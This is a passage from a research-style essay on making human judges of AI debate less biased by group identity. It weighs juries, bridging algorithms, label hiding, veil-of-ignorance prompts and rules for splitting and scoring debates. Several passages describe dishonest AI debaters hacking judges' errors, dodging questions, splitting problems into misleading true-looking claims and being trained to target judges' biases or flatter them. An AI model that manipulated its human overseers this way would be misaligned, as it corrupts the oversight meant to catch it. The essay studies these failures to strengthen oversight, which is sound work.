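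Working together for longer may bring more of the benefit. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors wrote better articles than teams made up entirely of one side or entirely of moderates. But editors choose what to work on and can spend months arguing over a paragraph. They also must follow Wikipedia's rules on sources and neutrality, and no comparable rules exist for moral verdicts.

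*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, argues for juries in AI debate. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might prevent this. A trick that works on one kind of judge may fail on another. The paper also warns that a jury won't correct an error if its members share the bias behind it.

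Voudouris, Witte and Akata think it is crucial to know how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, while the experiments by Carro and colleagues measured average performance on assigned statements. A panel of ranchers and vegans might do well on most questions about meat but still share one mistaken assumption about animals, which training would reward the debaters for finding.

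### Rewarding agreement across groups

Counting votes treats 61% support the same whether it comes from 61% of each group or from 27% of one and 95% of the other. Bridging methods distinguish these cases by rewarding conclusions that people accept across the usual lines of disagreement. The best-known example is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which users write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. In its basic form, the programme predicts each rating with this model:

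rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The constant μ is the average of all ratings. The rater intercept measures how generously a person rates in general. The two factors are positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the program estimates from the pattern of ratings, without using anyone's stated politics. If a rater and a note have factors with the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating. The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints would predict. A note appears publicly once its intercept reaches about 0.4, on a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

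The program chooses all these numbers to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors. As a result, when shared viewpoint and general helpfulness would explain the same ratings equally well, the model attributes them to shared viewpoint, so a note that only one side likes gets a low intercept.

To score debates this way, a developer would treat each debate as a note and each verdict as a rating, with 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Every judge would need to see many debates, since one verdict reveals little about a person's viewpoint. In the meat example, suppose μ is 0.5, rater intercepts are zero, and the model places ranchers at −1 and vegans at +1. Ignoring the penalties, a debate intercept of 0.11 and a debate factor of 0.34 reproduce the votes:

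Ranchers: 0.5 + 0.11 − 0.34 = 0.27

Vegans: 0.5 + 0.11 + 0.34 = 0.95

The intercept is 0.11, which is positive, so Alice wins. It would be the same whether ranchers made up 50% or 70% of the pool, because the model has separated what the two groups share from what divides them. But this result depends on where the model puts the neutral point on the scale of judges' factors. Adding the same amount to every judge's factor and adjusting the intercepts to compensate leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the ratings alone do not determine the neutral point. It also depends on the model's penalties, and a lopsided pool can shift it towards the larger group.

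The developer also has to decide how much agreement to require. If she declares Alice the winner whenever the intercept is above zero, the result is the same as giving each group half the votes. If she copies the Community Notes threshold of 0.4, a conclusion needs at least 90% support at the neutral point, and most contested moral debates will have no winner.

Evaluations of Community Notes suggest that notes which pass a strict threshold are mostly accurate, but that many good notes don't pass. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them accurate. The same year the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about American elections for which users had proposed accurate notes. For 74% of the posts, X did not show those notes to all users. In a simulation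 study, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm held back a substantial share of helpful notes, and a co-ordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes they disliked.

Leaving divisive cases undecided is a bigger problem for a developer than for a social network, which can leave a post without a note. The developer would have no verdicts to train on for the questions where group identity matters most. Community Notes also deals mainly with facts, so its record of accuracy is weak evidence of how well bridging would work on moral conclusions.

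### Which groups count, and how much

A developer who balances ranchers and vegans has decided that these are the groups that matter. Most people belong to neither group. They eat meat without knowing anybody who raises livestock, and they might judge Alice's arguments differently from both ranchers and vegans. The developer could also have divided the judges by religion, income or pet ownership.

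A group's influence depends on how she divides it. With one group of ranchers and one of vegans, weighted equally, the average log-odds in the example is (−1 + 3) ÷ 2, or +1. If she instead counted cattle, sheep, pig and poultry farmers as four separate groups with the same bias, the average would be (−4 + 3) ÷ 5, or −0.2, and Bob would win even though no judge had changed their mind.

Bridging avoids some of these choices by identifying the main division from the votes themselves. But with only one scale of viewpoints, it can miss a second division, such as one between religious and secular judges. It also doesn't account for why people disagree. Judges may have thought for years before disagreeing about whether only results matter in ethics, but the model will treat that disagreement the same way as loyalty to a group.

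Proportional shares are no more neutral than equal ones. If vegans were 3% of the population and the developer gave them half the weight, each vegan would count about 32 times as much as any other person. If she gave them 3% of the weight, the verdict would follow whatever meat-eaters wanted to believe. Equal weight makes sense if she wants to cancel bias, and proportional weight if she wants to represent the public. She should decide which she wants before she recruits any judges.

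For the biases to cancel, the two groups must also be about equally biased. Suppose ranchers have a bias of 4 and vegans a bias of 1, with *q* at 1. Their log-odds are −3 and +2, so a balanced pool averages −0.5 and picks the worse argument. If both biases were 2.5, the average would be +1. The developer could not detect this problem with a swap test, because it measures only the sum of the two biases, which is 5 in both cases. Ditto and colleagues found roughly equal bias among American liberals and conservatives, so a balanced panel of those two groups is easier to defend than one of ranchers and vegans.

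### Bland conclusions and unpopular ones

Bridging gives debaters a reason to make uncontroversial claims. If they choose their own answers, Alice will do better with "it is wrong to make animals suffer for no reason", which almost every rancher and vegan accepts, than with "eating meat is wrong". A model trained on such verdicts would give agreeable answers that don't much help someone decide whether to eat meat. Assigning opposite answers to a fixed question limits this problem, though Alice could still weaken her answer by arguing that eating meat is wrong only when an equally good meal without meat is available.

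This pressure towards common ground has some merit. Alice might stop relying on premises that only vegans accept and look for ones that ranchers share, such as the duty to look after animals in one's care. If she can reach the same conclusion from those premises, she has a better argument for the people she is trying to convince.

Bridging also penalizes a view that is correct but popular with only one group. If ranchers reject Alice's claim about weaning because of their experience with calves, the model will treat their knowledge as a viewpoint. A majority vote has the same weakness when the people who know most are a minority.

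Some conclusions are unwelcome to every group in the pool. If ranchers and vegans both had a bias of 2 against a better-argued conclusion, each would accept it only 27% of the time, and changing the groups' shares or the voting rule would not fix this. A panel of eighteenth-century planters and merchants from rival parties and churches might well have agreed that slavery was acceptable, and a bridging model would have scored that verdict highly because members of rival groups agreed on it. The developer would have needed to include enslaved people among the judges. In the debate about meat, animals cannot serve as judges, so the panel can only include members of the species that eats them.

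## Changing what the judge sees and is asked to do

A better panel or voting rule does not change how each judge weighs arguments. A developer can try to change that by editing what the judge reads or giving him a task before he votes. Researchers have tested several such methods, mostly on people assessing policies, studies or news, but the methods with the best evidence are not the ones best suited to a moral debate.

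### Hiding who holds a position

A rancher may discount Alice's argument because he associates it with vegans. If he could not tell which group favours which answer, he would have only the argument to go on. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) measured how much such knowledge matters. Cohen asked American students with firm political views to judge a welfare proposal in an invented newspaper report, which named the party that backed it. The generous version of the proposal paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 a month, stopped after 18 months and offered little else. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

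| Backed by | Version | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Democrats | Harsh | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Republicans | Harsh | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Liberals preferred the Democratic plan and conservatives preferred the Republican one, although the Democratic plan was harsh and the Republican plan was generous.

In a second study of 54 liberal students, those who saw no party label preferred the generous version (4.75) to the harsh one (3.31). The preference reversed among those who were told that Republicans backed the generous version (3.20) or that Democrats backed the harsh one (5.00). Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed the label as much as the others did. Without a label, students judged the content by their own values, which is what a developer would want from a judge.

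Telling judges to ignore the label would probably not be enough, because most already think they do. Cohen's students said that the details of the proposal had influenced them far more than their party's position. The label had also changed how they understood the proposal. In another study, 76% of liberals who read about a job training programme wrote an editorial supporting it. When the report added that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against it, and they were more likely to assume that it offered menial work or low wages.

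Cohen's samples were small, but the basic result is secure. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, write that "perhaps hundreds" of experiments have found that party labels influence opinions. The size of the effect varies widely. In two large experiments, Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakened the label's influence, while getting them to think harder did not. A debate supplies a lot of information, so labels may matter less there than in a short news report. But the researchers caution in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) that some people may search the details for clues to where their group stands.

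Moral conclusions often provide that clue by themselves. The developer can forbid Bob to say that every rancher agrees with him, but the rancher can still tell from "eating meat is wrong" which side the vegans are on. Cohen expected labels to have little effect on issues whose moral meaning is settled, such as abortion and the death penalty. Dennis Chong and Kevin Mullinix later found little effect for abortion in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*. In their summary for LSE (2019), they report that parties have the most influence when a policy is unfamiliar or ideologically ambiguous. The rancher could therefore read a perfectly edited transcript about meat and be as biased as before. Experiments that add or remove party labels measure the effect of the labels, as Coppock (2025) points out in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, and a judge who sees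 no label still has his loyalties.

Hiding the group works better when it is a removable detail, like the cause of the demonstration in *They Saw a Protest* or the identity of the protesters on the steps of the county office. It may also help with new questions, such as mirror-image organisms, on which ranchers and vegans have no known position. The developer can check her editing by asking people outside the judge pool to read a transcript and guess which answer ranchers would prefer. If about half guess correctly, she has hidden the group. In the meat debate, nearly everyone would guess correctly. Hiding the group also removes useful information. A statement about weaning deserves more weight when it comes from someone who has raised calves, and the judge can't give it that weight if he doesn't know who made it.

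Where Alice cannot hide the group, she could warn judges about its influence. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, told some American partisans that people often support a policy because their party does, and that this can lead them to back policies they would reject on closer reading. When the label said that Republicans in Congress supported the policies, the warning reduced the label's influence by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and by a marginally significant 6 points among Democrats. When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning had no significant effect. These results are mildly encouraging for Alice if she wants to tell the rancher that his group is influencing him, but Ferrari's participants heard the warning from a researcher, while the rancher would hear it from an opponent who wants his vote.

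### Asking about the opposite conclusion

Another approach leaves the transcript unchanged and has the judge ask himself whether he would accept the argument if it led to the opposite conclusion. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the opposite* (1984) with supporters and opponents of the death penalty, using the deterrence material from the 1979 experiment. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The general appeal made little difference, but the specific question largely removed the bias. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

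The failure of the general appeal fits Edwards and Smith's finding that students rated arguments for conclusions they disagreed with as weaker, even when told to ignore whether they agreed. Someone who already feels fair sees nothing to correct when told to be fair, but the specific question gives him a comparison to make.

The question also concerns the right quantity, the weight of Alice's argument rather than the rancher's prior belief, so he can go on thinking that Alice is probably wrong. In the earlier example, a judge who halved the weight of each of Alice's three arguments from 4 to 2, but accepted Bob's three in full, went from odds of 1:4 to 1:32. If he makes the weights equal, he ends back at 1:4, whether he raises Alice's to 4 or lowers Bob's to 2. The question makes him even-handed but doesn't settle how much weight an argument deserves, which matters when only Alice has good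 arguments. Three of hers would take him to 16:1 after the first correction and to 2:1 after the second.

The two experiments had only 150 participants in total, so the evidence for this well-regarded method is thin. Research on a different bias, anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, offers some support. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by a suggested value when they first listed reasons why it might be wrong, but those experts had no group interest in the answer.

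Moral arguments are harder to reverse than studies. A judge can imagine a study of deterrence finding the opposite with the same methods, but "a steer loses most of its life when it is slaughtered" cannot become an argument for slaughter. The judge can instead apply the argument's principle to a case where he dislikes the result. If Bob says that ranching deserves respect because families have lived by it for generations, a rancher judging the debate can ask whether he would accept the same defence of dogfighting. If Alice says that nobody should cause serious harm merely for pleasure, a vegan judge can ask whether she would accept that principle as an argument against her own flights abroad.

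People may answer such questions sincerely and still be wrong. In the lifeboat study by Uhlmann and colleagues, nearly everyone asked denied that the victim's race mattered to their answer, but it did affect liberals' answers. Showing the judge a real parallel argument would be safer than having him imagine one. A debate makes this easy because Alice has an incentive to find the parallel that most embarrasses Bob, and Bob can then explain why dogfighting is different. The rancher might also reply that he is surer that eating beef is acceptable than he is of any principle against it. On Rawls's view, that can be a good reason to reject a premise, so a developer should ask the judge to explain a "no" to the question rather than treat it as proof of bias.

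### Choosing without knowing one's own place

Rawls also suggested that people would choose fair principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own position in society. A judge behind the veil cannot tell whether a conclusion would help or hurt him, so the veil changes what he wants to be true without changing his beliefs about the facts.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested the idea in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People first decided what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they were, then answered the ordinary version of the question. This led them to make more utilitarian choices, meaning choices that produce more total benefit. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a real donation to one of two charities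 and a policy for self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations, including anchoring and the ordinary effect of taking another person's perspective.

A later experiment is closer to the problem of biased judges. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked people whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients, who would usually gain more years of life. Older participants tended to oppose this, but came to favour it when they considered which policy they would want if they did not know their own age. The researchers ran the study with 414 people, repeated it with 1,276, and concluded that the veil had eliminated the self-serving bias. But older people who oppose the policy are probably worried about getting a ventilator, while the rancher is worried about what his neighbours will think.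 Nobody in these experiments had to face a community that would disapprove of their answer.

In five studies published in 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues used the same device but reached a different moral conclusion. The 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of an unequal group. Those who did not know their own position in the group were more likely to have the assistant help the worst-off. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, when switching would have benefited them.

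The difference between these results supports the old objection that the veil has a moral theory built into it. Suppose that one person's death would save five others, and the judge is equally likely to be any of the six. He has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the one dies and a 1/6 chance otherwise, so if he wants to live, he will choose the sacrifice. The economist John Harsanyi used equal chances like these to argue for utilitarianism. Rawls gave his imagined choosers no probabilities and concluded that they would protect the worst-off. The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other, because they offered people different options, but they show how much people's judgments depend on the wording of the task.

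In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman accept part of this and argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics. A judge who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five would say that the exercise had added a bias. He would have a point, because the calculation ignores the difference between killing and letting die.

In the meat debate, the developer would also have to say whom the judge might turn out to be, and that choice would settle the question Alice and Bob are debating. If the judge might be any member of a ranching family of four or any of their 200 cattle, he has a 98% chance of being an animal, which nearly decides the debate in Alice's favor. If he can only be a person, Bob has the advantage. Rawls left animals outside his theory of justice, while the philosopher Mark Rowlands has argued for including them behind the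 veil. The veil works much better for the protest on the county steps, where a judge could ask what rule the police should follow if he did not know whether he would be a rancher, a vegan or a clerk trying to get to work.

### Making an unwelcome conclusion less threatening

If the rancher resists Alice because agreeing with her would threaten his sense of who he is, strengthening that sense in another way might make him more willing to listen. Psychologists call this self-affirmation, and they usually have people write for a few minutes about a value that matters to them. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested it in three experiments in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*. Of the studies in this literature, the third experiment is the most similar to judging a moral debate.

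In that experiment, 64 Stanford students with strong views on abortion read a three-page debate between Eric, who was pro-choice, and Mike, who was pro-life. The researchers had collected the most persuasive arguments they could find for each side. After reading, half the students wrote about their most important value and half about one that mattered little to them. The list of values excluded any that might bear on abortion. The students then rated both debaters on nine-point scales for qualities such as reasonableness and intelligence.

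Students who had not affirmed a value rated the debater on their own side 1.74 points higher than the other, compared with 1.00 point among students who had written about a value. Those who had written about a value also reported a smaller rise in confidence in their own views after the debate. The gap was smaller mostly because they rated their own side's debater lower, at 5.76 rather than 6.17. They rated the other debater higher, at 4.76 rather than 4.43, but that difference could be chance. Most of the improvement seemed to come from pro-choice students. Writing about a value reduced the gap by 1.3 points among them and by less than 0.2 among pro-life students, though the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.

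If a judge's identity bias fell in the same proportion, *b* would drop from 0.75 to about 0.43 in the earlier model of who wins a debate. Alice, who has a clearly better argument (*q* = 1) but an unwelcome conclusion, would then win 64% of the time instead of 56%. Ratings are not votes, so this is only a rough estimate of what the method could achieve.

The other two experiments had mixed results on whether people change their minds. In both, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read a report attacking their position. In the first (72 students), those who wrote about a valued trait thought better of the report than those who listed what they had recently eaten and drunk, but their opinion of the death penalty did not move reliably further. In the second, the researchers praised some students for an outstanding score on a test of social perception. Of these, 62% moved at least two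 points towards the report's position on a seven-point scale, compared with 40% of the others.

Later work has been less consistent. In 2010 Kevin Binning and colleagues found that self-affirmation made American voters less partisan in judging the 2008 presidential candidates. But large school trials of a similar exercise, meant to raise the marks of minority pupils, found weaker effects than the first studies or none. Sherman et al. (2009), in *Affirmed yet unaware*, mention experiments in which affirmation made people less open-minded in negotiation or led them to process information less deeply. Their own studies found that affirmation worked less well when people knew its purpose. It may therefore work less well for a paid judge, who will soon guess the purpose if he has to write about his sense of humour before each of a hundred verdicts.

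Kahan has applied a similar idea to courts. In a 2011 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, he suggested that judges write opinions that people with opposing values can accept without feeling that the court despises them. He also urged judges to openly acknowledge the strength of the losing side's case, a habit he calls aporia. He mainly wanted to help the losing side see the court as neutral. These are proposals, not experimental results, and the public reading an opinion is in a different position from the judge who wrote it.

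A developer could still use the second proposal by having each judge write down the best argument for the side he is about to reject. This might make it easier for the rancher to admit, at least to himself, that Alice's point about pasture is good. The first proposal is riskier if the debaters carry it out. If Alice wins more often after she praises ranchers, training will teach both debaters to praise them. Any affirmation should therefore come from the developer and concern something unrelated to cattle.

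Self-affirmation is otherwise well suited to moral questions, because it can be used without knowing the correct answer and doesn't favour any moral theory. It should also have little effect on a judge who rejects Alice's premise for considered reasons, since he isn't rejecting it to defend himself against a threat.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying judges for correct answers gives them a reason to put accuracy above loyalty to their group. In surveys, supporters of the president's party often describe the economy as healthier than opponents do. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran two nationally representative surveys in which they offered some people money for correct answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both methods significantly reduced the difference between the parties.

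Prior and colleagues infer that many partisans give the flattering answer even when they know, or could work out, a less flattering one. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) investigated the same possibility in two experiments and also found that small payments reduced partisan gaps. If that inference is right, payment works partly by changing what people report rather than how they weigh evidence. Payment would still help if the rancher privately thinks Alice argued better but votes for Bob out of loyalty. It would help less if he sincerely finds her argument weak.

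In 2023 Steve Rathje and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans to test whether payment changes how people judge true and false political news headlines. Paying for correct judgements reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more likely to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

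All these payments depended on a record of the right answer. The developer has no such record for "eating meat is wrong", and the obvious substitutes reward something other than being right. If she pays $1 to each judge who votes with the majority, a vegan who thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority will choose Bob can expect 80 cents for voting for him and 20 cents for voting for Alice. The vegan is then paid to predict the ranchers' votes, much as participants in Rathje's experiment were paid to spot what their allies would like. Paying for agreement with a panel of ethicists would teach judges to predict the views of ethicists whom the developer had chosen. She could also pay judges for giving the same verdict on two cases that differ only in which group is involved, but a judge could earn the full amount by always voting for whoever speaks first.

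Payment therefore suits the factual parts of a debate, and using it requires separating them from the rest and choosing a scoring rule. Appeals that do not involve money could cover the other parts. Mullinix (2018) reminded Americans of their civic duty before they considered tax and education policies, and this sometimes led them to set aside their party's endorsement and use information about the policy. But a general appeal to fairness achieved little in the death penalty experiment, so such appeals may not work reliably.

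### Which methods to try first

The table ranks the methods twice, from 1 (best) to 5. The first ranking is based on how well experiments support each method on the questions researchers have tested, and the second on how well the method suits a moral debate with no answer key.

| Method | Strength of evidence | Fit to moral debates |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding group labels | 1 | 3 |
| Paying for accuracy | 2 | 5 |
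| Veil of ignorance | 3 | 4 |
| Considering the opposite | 4 | 1 |
| Self-affirmation | 5 | 2 |

The middle of the first ranking is debatable because the veil experiments are larger than many of the payment experiments, but they mostly measured a change in moral choices, while the payment experiments measured partisan bias directly. The second ranking depends on the debate. Hiding labels would rank first for the protest on the steps and last for the debate about meat.

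A developer could hide removable labels straight away, since editing a transcript takes little work. Considering the opposite is the best candidate for a new experiment, because it suits moral arguments well and has had little testing on them. She could add a consider-the-opposite question to the verdict form for a random half of the judges and run the swap test on both halves. At about 510 judges per cell, with two groups, two versions and two forms, she would need roughly 4,100 people to have a good chance of detecting a halving of *D* from 35 points. The same test could assess self-affirmation but not hiding, because deleting who was protesting makes the two versions identical.

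## Changing how the debate is divided and scored

A developer can also leave the judge as he is and change the rules of the debate. She can give him a smaller question, reward the debaters for how much they change his view instead of for his final view, or let a debater overrule some of his answers.

### Splitting a question into smaller claims

Researchers first split debates to deal with evasive debaters, not with judges' group identity. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered judges away from the weak parts of their case. The team then made each debater break an argument into two to four claims. The opponent objected to one claim, and the next round dealt only with that objection. This continued until a narrow claim remained, and whoever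 won that claim won the whole debate.

A judge who sees only a narrow claim may also not notice what is at stake for their group. This could happen if Alice argues that the law should ban factory farming and the developer sends each of her claims to a different judge, who sees nothing else.

| Claim | Kind | Group significance when judged alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A sow in a standard breeding crate cannot turn around. | Factual | Little, since anyone can measure a crate |
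| 2. Sows that cannot turn around show signs of lasting distress. | Factual | Some, since campaigners often say it |
| 3. When a country bans a method of production, imports replace less than half of the lost output. | Factual | Little, since few people could say which side it helps |
| 4. It is wrong to cause an animal lasting distress without a strong reason. | Moral | Little, since ranchers and vegans both accept it |
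| 5. Cheaper meat is not a strong enough reason. | Moral | Strong |
| 6. The law should forbid serious wrongs even when people's livelihoods depend on them. | Moral | None to do with meat, but some to do with government |

Separating factual claims from moral ones does not separate neutral claims from loaded ones. Claim 4 is moral, but hardly anyone would dispute it, while the rancher would know at once which side he was on if he read a factual claim about methane from cattle. Claim 6 doesn't mention animals, but it resembles the survey items about government interference that Kahan uses to measure individualism, so the rancher might reject it out of loyalty to a different group. Claim 5 is the hardest to disguise. The developer could replace "meat" with "a product", but whether a low price justifies distress may depend on whether the product is food or fur, so the judge would be answering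 a different question.

Someone also has to decide whether the six claims together justify a ban. That person must see the conclusion, so the bias that Edwards and Smith found could affect the decision. This step needs careful judging, because Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down misleadingly, into claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer.

Bob can undo much of the benefit of splitting the question if he chooses which claim to debate. Suppose Alice has the better argument on every claim by *q* = 1, and a rancher has a bias of 2 on claim 5 and none on the others. Alice wins 73% of the time if they debate claim 3, but only 27% if they debate claim 5, which is no better than with the undivided question. Training would teach Bob to pick claim 5 every time. If the developer picked the claim at random, Alice would win 65% of the time on average,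 but a single false claim among the six would escape scrutiny in five debates out of six. The developer might do better to let Bob choose and send claim 5 to a balanced panel of ranchers and vegans, since splitting the question would at least let her see which claim needs one.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. Experts read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with supporting claims and quotations. Other experts added quotations that counted against the claim. Judges estimated how likely each step was to hold, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. With a pass mark the researchers chose afterwards to keep errors rare, the method accepted 10 of 24 true conclusions and 1 of 25 false ones. With another pass mark, only 60% of the conclusions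 it accepted were true. Judges often failed to notice missing evidence, which is an easy mistake when one sees only a fragment. They also had no strong opinions about the reviews, so the experiment provides no evidence on group identity.

### Arguments that survive a mistake

In a long chain of claims, one biased answer can decide the result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and most in fact do not, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she named. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one of those at random. If she says that 50 papers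 out of 99 support her, a single false one would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the proposed rule, he can win by pointing this out.

The argument for a ban has six claims and needs all of them. If one is false, Bob has a 1 in 6 chance of picking it at random. This makes the argument more fragile than the case built on two thirds of the papers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, impose a similar requirement on a protocol in which Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's claims and she has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. They want to stop a dishonest debater from splitting an easy question into claims so difficult that nobody can find the flaw. However, a correct argument loses if Alice cannot find a less fragile version of it.

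She could strengthen her argument by giving three separate grounds for a ban, such as suffering, antibiotic resistance and polluted rivers, each sufficient on its own. Suppose judges wrongly reject each sound ground 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, they reject all three about 3% of the time. If loyalty to ranching causes the errors, judges who reject one ground will tend to reject the others, and they could reject all three as often as 30% of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about having AI systems do safety research, identifies this as a general weakness of debate and of splitting tasks, because neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. Li and colleagues do not address this problem. They treat human judgement as a black box that supplies the answer to the last claim, so any bias in that answer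 carries into the result.

Splitting the question also prevents a judge from using his considered views about the conclusion to revise his approval of a claim, as Rawls would allow. A judge who approves claim 4 or claim 6 without knowing where it leads may later find that he has helped to establish a conclusion he thinks is plainly false. The developer could show all the judges the finished argument and let them withdraw their approval of a claim with a written reason, but this would bring back the group significance that she split the question to remove.

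### Rewarding the change in a judge's view

Oxford-style debates are scored by how the audience's opinions change. The audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side whose share rises more wins. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 of these debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. The winning teams took up more of the points their opponents introduced during the discussion, mostly to challenge them, which is the behaviour a developer would hope to reward.

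In terms of odds, the change in a judge's view is

ln(posterior odds) − ln(prior odds) = ln(likelihood ratio)

The judge's prior belief cancels out, leaving only the weight he gave the arguments. Suppose Alice's case against eating meat deserves a weight of 4 and Bob's reply deserves a weight of 2 in the other direction. A fair judge would then double his odds that Alice is right.

| Judge | Odds before | Weight given to Alice | Weight given to Bob | Odds after | Winner by final view | Winner by change |
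|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and undecided | 1:1 | 4 | 2 | 2:1 | Alice | Alice |
| Fair rancher with a strong prior belief | 1:16 | 4 | 2 | 1:8 | Bob | Alice |
| Undecided rancher who ignores unwelcome arguments | 1:1 | 1 | 2 | 1:2 | Bob | Bob |

The fair rancher still thinks Alice is probably wrong, but he found her case stronger than Bob's, and the new score gives her credit for that. The new score does not help her with the rancher who ignored her, because it measures the weight he gives her case, and his bias affects that weight.

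The benefit of the new rule therefore depends on where the bias lies. In the earlier model of who wins a debate, suppose that 1.5 of a rancher's bias of 2 comes from his prior belief and 0.5 from the weight he gives the arguments. With *q* = 1, Alice's chance of winning rises from 27% to 62% when the developer scores the change. If the two amounts are swapped, it rises only to 38%. Coppock's finding that opposing groups usually move in the same direction by similar amounts suggests that the first case may be common, at least for information about policy.

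The debates about unfamiliar science allow a rough check of these scoring methods because the correct answers are known. Carro and colleagues found that most judges who began with a false general belief were still wrong afterwards, although more of them were right than before. The correct side would therefore lose a majority vote of these judges but win if the debate were scored by the change in votes. Scoring by change is also biased, however, because whichever side started behind would gain from a debate that only confused people.

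### Ceilings and false starting views

Unpopular positions have this advantage in public debates. In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), the economist Alex Tabarrok compared votes before and after Intelligence Squared debates and found that the minority side tended to gain. If the teams are evenly matched, opinion should not shift predictably, because people who could foresee changing their minds would already have done so. Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* adds that a side that starts with no supporters cannot lose, because its vote share cannot fall.

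Part of the explanation is that a popular side has less room to gain votes. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates in the same series, found seven in which the side supporting the motion began with at least 60% of the vote. That side lost six of them, although popular sides opposing a motion showed no such pattern. In a debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, supporters of the motion began with 57% of the vote and opponents with 25%. The team supporting the motion persuaded 44% of opponents and 39% of the undecided, while the other team persuaded 26% of supporters and 33% of the undecided. But 26% of the supporters was about 15 points of the total vote and 44% of the opponents was 11, so the more persuasive team finished one point down and lost.

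A developer can avoid the ceiling by asking judges for probabilities and scoring the change in log-odds. An argument that doubles the odds moves one judge from 50% to 67% and another from 90% to 95%, and both changes count equally. But this method also makes tiny changes near certainty count heavily. Going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 50% to 91%, so she would need to cap extreme answers here too.

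Judges who misreport their starting view are harder to deal with. Tabarrok suspected that many "undecided" voters were lying, and doubted that 30% of an audience could have no opinion on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. Open to Debate, which now runs the series, reports that the winner's share of the decided vote rises by 10.3 percentage points on average, but voters who falsely claimed to be undecided could account for some of that rise. Epstein directs the Soho Forum, a New York debating series. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, he describes a case there in which one side published a message proposing that supporters game the vote. He thinks that most people vote honestly and that cheats on the two sides tend to cancel out, but he treats any margin under 5% as a tie, which covered 14 of the forum's first 60 debates.

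A rancher who wants Bob to win could do the same. Suppose he starts at odds of 1:4 and Alice's arguments move him to 1:2. If he says he started at 1:1, he appears to have moved towards Bob. The developer could ask for his opinion weeks earlier, among many other questions, before he knows what he will judge. She could also assign some ranchers at random to give their opinion without hearing the debate, and compare their average with that of the ranchers who heard it. No rancher would then report an opinion both before and after the debate, but she would need many more judges for each debate.

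The proposal *AI safety via market making* gets the starting view from a model instead. One AI system predicts what a person will think at the end of the process, and a second is rewarded for producing text that moves the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The person cannot fake the starting view, but the first system learns to predict what a rancher will think after hearing everything, so its predictions include any effect of his loyalties.

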